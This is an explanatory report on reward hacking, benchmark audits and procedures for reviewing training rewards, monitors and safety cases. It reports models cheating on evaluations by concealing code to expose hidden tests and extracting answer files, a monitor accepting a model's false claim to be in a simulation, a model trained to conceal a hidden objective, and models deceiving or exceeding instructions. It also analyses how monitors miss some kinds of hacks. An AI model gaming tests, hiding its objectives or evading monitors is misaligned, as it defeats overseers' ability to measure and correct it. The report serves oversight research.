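A scoring rule can also determine a benchmark's result when every item is sound. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some runs, the model concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three estimates of the model's time horizon.

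| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The standard rule counts attempts that used a shortcut as failures. This may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Discarding those attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. METR does not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

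The three rules would give nearly the same result for a model that almost never cheats, but they change GPT-5.6 Sol's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard rule puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, although 270 hours would be far more than METR has reported for either. The choice of rule matters here partly because the model tends to cheat and partly because it is more capable, since a weaker model might fail to extract the hidden code even if it tried.

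### Who audits, and at what cost

Reviewing tasks by hand takes a lot of work. OpenAI's two audits needed at least 828 and 1,430 individual reviews by engineers. Language models make the work cheaper. Yu and colleagues spent $4.98 for each task whose tests they strengthened, compared with $80 for the earlier method. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical model of how different AI models answer each item to flag possible wrong labels, which leaves people with far fewer items to check. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

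Many auditors have a stake in the result. OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, and its first audit examined tasks its own model had failed, where corrections would tend to raise the model's score. But OpenAI was criticising a benchmark it had helped create, and later one it had recommended. Epoch discloses that OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

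Independent auditors avoid some of these conflicts but may be ignored. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one person's audit of the full set. The auditor judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable and reported the problem to the maintainers but got no reply.

### Repair or retirement

A benchmark is worth repairing if its maintainers can correct the faults one by one and models have not been exposed to the answers. FrontierMath largely met both conditions. After a repair, the maintainers must retest older models and tell anyone who has reused the items, because later benchmarks often copy labels, including incorrect ones, from earlier benchmarks.

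Memorisation is a stronger reason to retire a benchmark than faulty tests, because correcting the tests does not remove memorised solutions from a model. SWE-bench Verified had both problems. It is less clear whether SWE-bench Pro should be retired. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, while other researchers revised 102 of 119 tasks publicly reported as faulty. Of those 102, 75 had overly narrow tests. Aggarwal and Hu's judges also flagged 201 of the 656 tasks outside those 75, so many faults probably remain.

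A benchmark can also become unsuitable for ranking the best models while remaining useful for weaker ones. This happens when the leading models' scores differ by less than the faulty items could account for. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three systems in Yu and colleagues' study scored 78.8%, 77.4% and 76.8%, while OpenAI had found faults in 16.4% of the tasks. Those faults would be much less likely to reverse the order of two models scoring 20% and 50%.

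Retiring a benchmark helps only if its replacement is better. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July, after finding faults that an audit in February could have revealed.

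## Procedures for periodic review

OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Pro only after recommending it, and developers have often found faults in their own rewards just as late. A planned review is a way to look for such faults before anybody complains. Its designers have to decide what to record, what to check, how many attempts to read, when to look and who may act on the result. Developers already use some of the proposed procedures and researchers have tested a few, but the rest are only suggestions.

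### What to record

A reviewer can't tell whether a reward has gone out of date without knowing what its designers expected it to do. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose a document that states what a system optimises and why, and that the designers keep updating while the system is in use. Model cards, a common form of documentation, describe a model at one moment and leave out why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it, and what evidence would count against those expectations.

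*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes three of the six sections in a Reward Report. One covers performance measures and ways the system might fail, one covers the outside parties it will deal with, and one includes a log of changes. For the coding assistant, the developers might record that passing the tests earns a reward of 1, that they expect it to repair the program without editing the tests, and that they will reconsider the reward if the pass rate rises while engineers reject more of the passing fixes. When users start asking for web pages, the next reviewer can see from this record that the developers wrote the reward for bug fixes.

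Gilbert and colleagues give example reports for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, the game-playing system MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and a traffic-control project. The examples show that the format suits very different systems, but they don't test whether it helps anyone find a fault sooner. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) suggests that regulators could also use such reports.

A rubric's criteria, weights and pass mark need a single version number. The assistant's rubric gave 3 for fixing the bug, 1 for explaining the change and −2 for editing the test files. An attempt that does all three earns 4/6, or 0.67, and passes if the pass mark is 0.6. If somebody raises the penalty to −4, the same attempt earns 4/8, or 0.5, and fails. A developer who had saved only the list of criteria couldn't explain the difference. The version should also cover the grading model and everything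 it receives, since graders at both OpenAI and Anthropic received reasoning that nobody had meant them to see. This work is continuous, and Liu and colleagues count long-term maintenance among the practical burdens of reward models.

Reviewers also need transcripts of the agents' attempts. OpenAI recommends storing these where nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. When someone discovers a new kind of hack, investigators can then search old training runs for it.

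### What to check

Developers can find some faults in a hand-written reward with simple arithmetic, before anyone trains on it. Suppose the coding assistant earns 1 for a fix and loses 5 for deleting a user's data, so that five extra fixes offset one deletion. A reckless method that raises the success rate from 60% to 80% but deletes data in 2% of attempts earns 0.7 on average, compared with 0.6 for the careful method, so training would favour the reckless one. If the developers would accept at most one deletion per 1,000 extra fixes, the penalty has to be at least 1,000.

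Reviewers can also invent a few attempts, score them with the reward, and check whether it ranks them as the developers would. The list might include a clean fix, an honest failure, a fix that edits the tests, and an attempt that repeats one rewarded step many times. The last case would expose the problem with the reward of 0.1 per test run described earlier, which gave twenty test runs a higher score than a working fix. Booth and colleagues found that the experts they studied tended to judge actions one at a time. That finding is a reason to make these checks, but it doesn't show whether they work. The checks take almost no effort, but they cover only the outcomes a reviewer thinks of.

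The reviewer can also check whether the policy can solve the task as intended. Anthropic asks outside organisations that run cybersecurity tests on its unreleased models to confirm that every task is solvable in principle, because agents that can't complete a task often look for a way around it. For a bug fix, the reviewer can test whether the grader accepts a correct repair that differs from the original, since many tests in SWE-bench Verified accepted only one solution.

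Anthropic also asks these organisations to have the model under test look for holes in its closed environment, under close supervision and without internet access. OpenAI's guidelines similarly recommend using versions of the model saved during training to attack training environments. Such tests suit repeated reviews because a recent version may find an opening that last year's model could not.

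Finally, a person or a model has to read attempts that scored well, since successful hacks are among them. A model reader should preferably have had no part in training. A training grader that accepts invented statistics will probably accept them again if asked a second time. The reward also has to exclude the second grader's scores, or the policy may learn to exploit that grader too. In experiments, researchers have used separate graders to measure overoptimisation and to judge the results of EvoRS.

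### How many attempts to read

If a policy hacks in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, and a detector catches a fraction $d$ of the hacks, a random sample of $n$ transcripts shows none with probability $(1-pd)^n$. To bring that probability down to 5%, the sample has to satisfy

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-pd)}.$$

| Hacking rate to rule out | Transcripts needed, detector catches every hack | Transcripts needed, detector misses one in five |
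|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 3,744 |

These numbers apply only if every transcript in the sample is clean. If one of the 299 contains a hack, the reviewer needs to extend the sample to a total of 473 transcripts and find no further hacks to reach the same conclusion about a rate of 1%.

The figures apply to each environment separately. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 environments equally often, and the policy hacks every time in one of them and never in the others. The overall rate is 0.1%, and a sample of 299 transcripts drawn from all the environments has a 74% chance of including none from the faulty one. Checking every environment to the 1% standard takes 299 transcripts from each, or 299,000 in total. At ten minutes per transcript, that is nearly 50,000 hours of reading, about a year's work for 25 people. Training will have changed the policy by the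 time the results are in.

Developers therefore use automated detectors to read the transcripts. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean transcripts, people have to review about 3,000 false alarms, which takes 500 hours at the same pace. But the calculation treats the detector's misses as random. If the detector misses one hack in five because it can't recognise a certain type, a policy that uses only that type will look clean in a sample of any size.

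Real detectors have such gaps. As described earlier, a monitor that read Claude Mythos 5's reasoning accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably. Reviewers should therefore examine what a policy did as well as its explanation. Using an AI agent to investigate the transcripts introduces further errors. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that his analysis agents' reports were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

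A developer can estimate the miss rate by planting known hacks among the transcripts. If the detector finds 80 of 100, the right-hand column of the table applies. The estimate holds only for hacks that resemble the planted ones, so people still need to read some transcripts that the detector passed.

### When to review

| Occasion | What a review then can catch | Main weakness | Experience so far |
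|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date or number of steps | Faults nobody thought to monitor | A new fault does damage until the next review | Li and colleagues tested reviews every five steps |
| New model generation | Hacks that were beyond the previous model | The policy also changes within a generation | Anthropic updated its monitoring tools for each generation |
| Changed task mix | Tasks the grader was not built for | Users' requests can change before developers notice | Anthropic recertified repaired environments before reusing them |
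| Drifting scores | Saturated criteria, or a growing gap from a trusted test | A reward can look healthy while the policy cheats | Experiments have measured such gaps |
| Incident | Faults that other checks missed | The harm has already happened | OpenAI and Anthropic both reviewed training afterwards |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that leading developers schedule tests for dangerous abilities, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. Reviewing rewards at the same points would be convenient but may not be frequent enough. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time and reviews take place every 100 training steps, a fault will affect 50 steps on average before the next review.

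Each new model generation is a good time for a thorough review because the experiments on capability thresholds found sudden changes that smaller models gave no sign of. Reviewing once per generation wasn't enough for Anthropic, whose supply of environments outgrew what its checks could cover within months. New environments therefore also need a review when they are added to the training mix.

Live monitoring can allow a faster response than periodic review. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If a critical security boundary is involved, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The same rule would suit a sudden rise in reward hacking, but not a fault like the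 reward for creature words, which looked harmless for months.

A reasonable approach is to run low-effort checks continuously, start a full review whenever the model or task mix changes, and set a maximum interval between reviews in case nothing else triggers one. Predictable dates would be a problem if a policy behaved differently before each review. Ordinary training does little to encourage the kind of foresight this requires, which is also behind the ratchet effect, but varying the dates is an easy precaution.

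### Who decides

The people who built an environment know best what it should reward and can usually repair it fastest, but they also have a reason to keep it in use. During its April freeze, Anthropic left the repairs to the builders but required recertification afterwards. A separate team is less attached to an environment, though it can also dismiss correct warnings.

Reviews by outside evaluators don't depend on a model's release date. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, describes their assignments. Apollo will spend four months testing several claims, including that training did not encourage models to work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests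 missed. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training.

OpenAI says the evaluators may see source code, training data and monitoring systems if their work requires it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics consider this access too narrow, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages and that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied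 that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff.

An outsider reviewing rewards may be able to read a grader's code without learning why its designer chose a threshold or which complaint led to the last change. A good Reward Report would include some of this information, but only what its writers chose to record.

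### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, supported by evidence, that the risks of using a system for a particular purpose are acceptable. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, and aviation and other industries also use it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as deploy.

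In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Under its guidelines, agents and people review the training data, and developers adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment and never give automated graders the model's reasoning. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of the model.

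卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI reviews a training run. Someone from another team writes a dissent report with any flaws they find in the safety argument and an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The documents then go to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the run. If a new discovery undermines the argument, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run.

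For the coding assistant, the team might claim that hacks make up less than 1% of rewarded attempts in every environment. Its evidence would be a clean sample from each one, large enough to allow for the detector's measured miss rate. The dissenter might point out that the team measured the miss rate only on bug fixes, although a tenth of the tasks are now web pages. The team would then have to test the detector on web pages or remove those tasks.

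Giving each leader a veto stops more unsafe runs than a majority vote does, but also stops more safe ones. Suppose three leaders judge independently, and each spots half of the unsafe runs and wrongly objects to 10% of the safe ones. With individual vetoes, they stop 87.5% of unsafe runs and 27.1% of safe ones. With a majority vote, they stop 50% and 2.8%. Leaders who read the same document will make some of the same mistakes, so the real benefit of a veto is probably smaller.

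In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development or deployment. The procedure is too new to have a record of preventing faults.

### What an audit of the finished model adds

A review of the reward can show that it favoured bad behaviour, but not how far the model has generalised from that behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues created a model for which this difference mattered and tested whether auditors could find the problem.

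In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives", researchers trained a language model on invented documents that described 52 errors in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors. It began to exploit the other five as well, although training had never rewarded this, and it exploited new errors that it read about in news articles while answering questions. It had learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. A review of the training reward could have listed the 47 errors without revealing this wider tendency.

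The researchers also trained the model to conceal its objective, then gave it to four teams who knew nothing about the objective or the model's training. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and its training data all discovered the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not discover it. The successful teams found the small set of documents about reward-model errors. The fastest used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, but a simpler search of the training data could have found the same documents.

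Access to the training data seems to matter a great deal, which is another reason to keep records. Real cases may be harder than the experiment, where the model's objective depended on facts stated openly in a few documents. A habit learned from thousands of slightly flawed rewards may leave no such evidence. But the model was also deliberately trained in concealment, which may have made the test harder than normal. The experiment also can't show precisely how much each kind of access helped, because there were only four teams and they differed in size and background.

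An audit can fail because the model recognises that it is being tested. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic warned in its 2026 risk report that its models may do this more often than researchers can detect. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tried to make automated audits more convincing in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. An auditing agent set up debugging tasks with an impossible test and told Claude Sonnet 4.5 not to change the tests. A judge model then compared each audit with a record of real use and had to identify which was real.

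When the agent invented the whole setting, the judge mistook the audit for real use 4.6% of the time. Giving the agent real instructions, tools and software projects raised this to 32.8%. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell audits from real use. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about the less realistic audits, but the experiment covered five scenarios and mainly one model, and most of the improved audits were still recognisable as audits.

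An audit can also miss a problem because it doesn't test the situation in which the problem occurs. Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of behaviour as serious as that in its cybersecurity incidents. It had never tested a model on an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added a simulation of this kind, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

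### Cost, delay and false assurance

Reviews use computing power and staff time. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, according to Help Net Security, and stricter security for training environments significantly delayed research. OpenAI accepts that its new requirements slow model releases.

Developers can limit the work of review by checking environments in proportion to the harm a fault could do and dropping those they lack the resources to check. They can also justify the work by showing how much is lost when problems are found late. Anthropic discarded only three days of training because it noticed Mythos Preview's habits early, whereas OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed more deception and a tendency to exceed its instructions, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently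 Aligned*. The comparison supports early checks in general, but it supports reviews of rewards only if a flawed reward contributed to Astra's behaviour, which nobody has established.

False assurance is a harder problem, because a document that looks careful can make people less watchful. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that approves a decision already made. They criticise AI researchers for arguing that a finished system is safe because tests found nothing wrong, whereas aircraft makers also rely on the engineering decisions they made throughout development. OpenAI's proposal partly meets this criticism by requiring an argument before training continues. But Feakins and colleagues also object to making a separate safety case for each stage, since a decision at one stage can create a danger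 at another.

Greenblatt has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They disagree partly about what developers would do in practice, where incentives matter. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, argued that the industry needs to look beyond specific rules to its culture.

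A review can't create that culture, but it can be designed to make it easier to tell when the review is only a formality. If a developer publishes how many planted hacks its detector missed, how many environments reviewers rejected and how the training team answered the dissent report, outsiders can judge whether the review ever changes anything.
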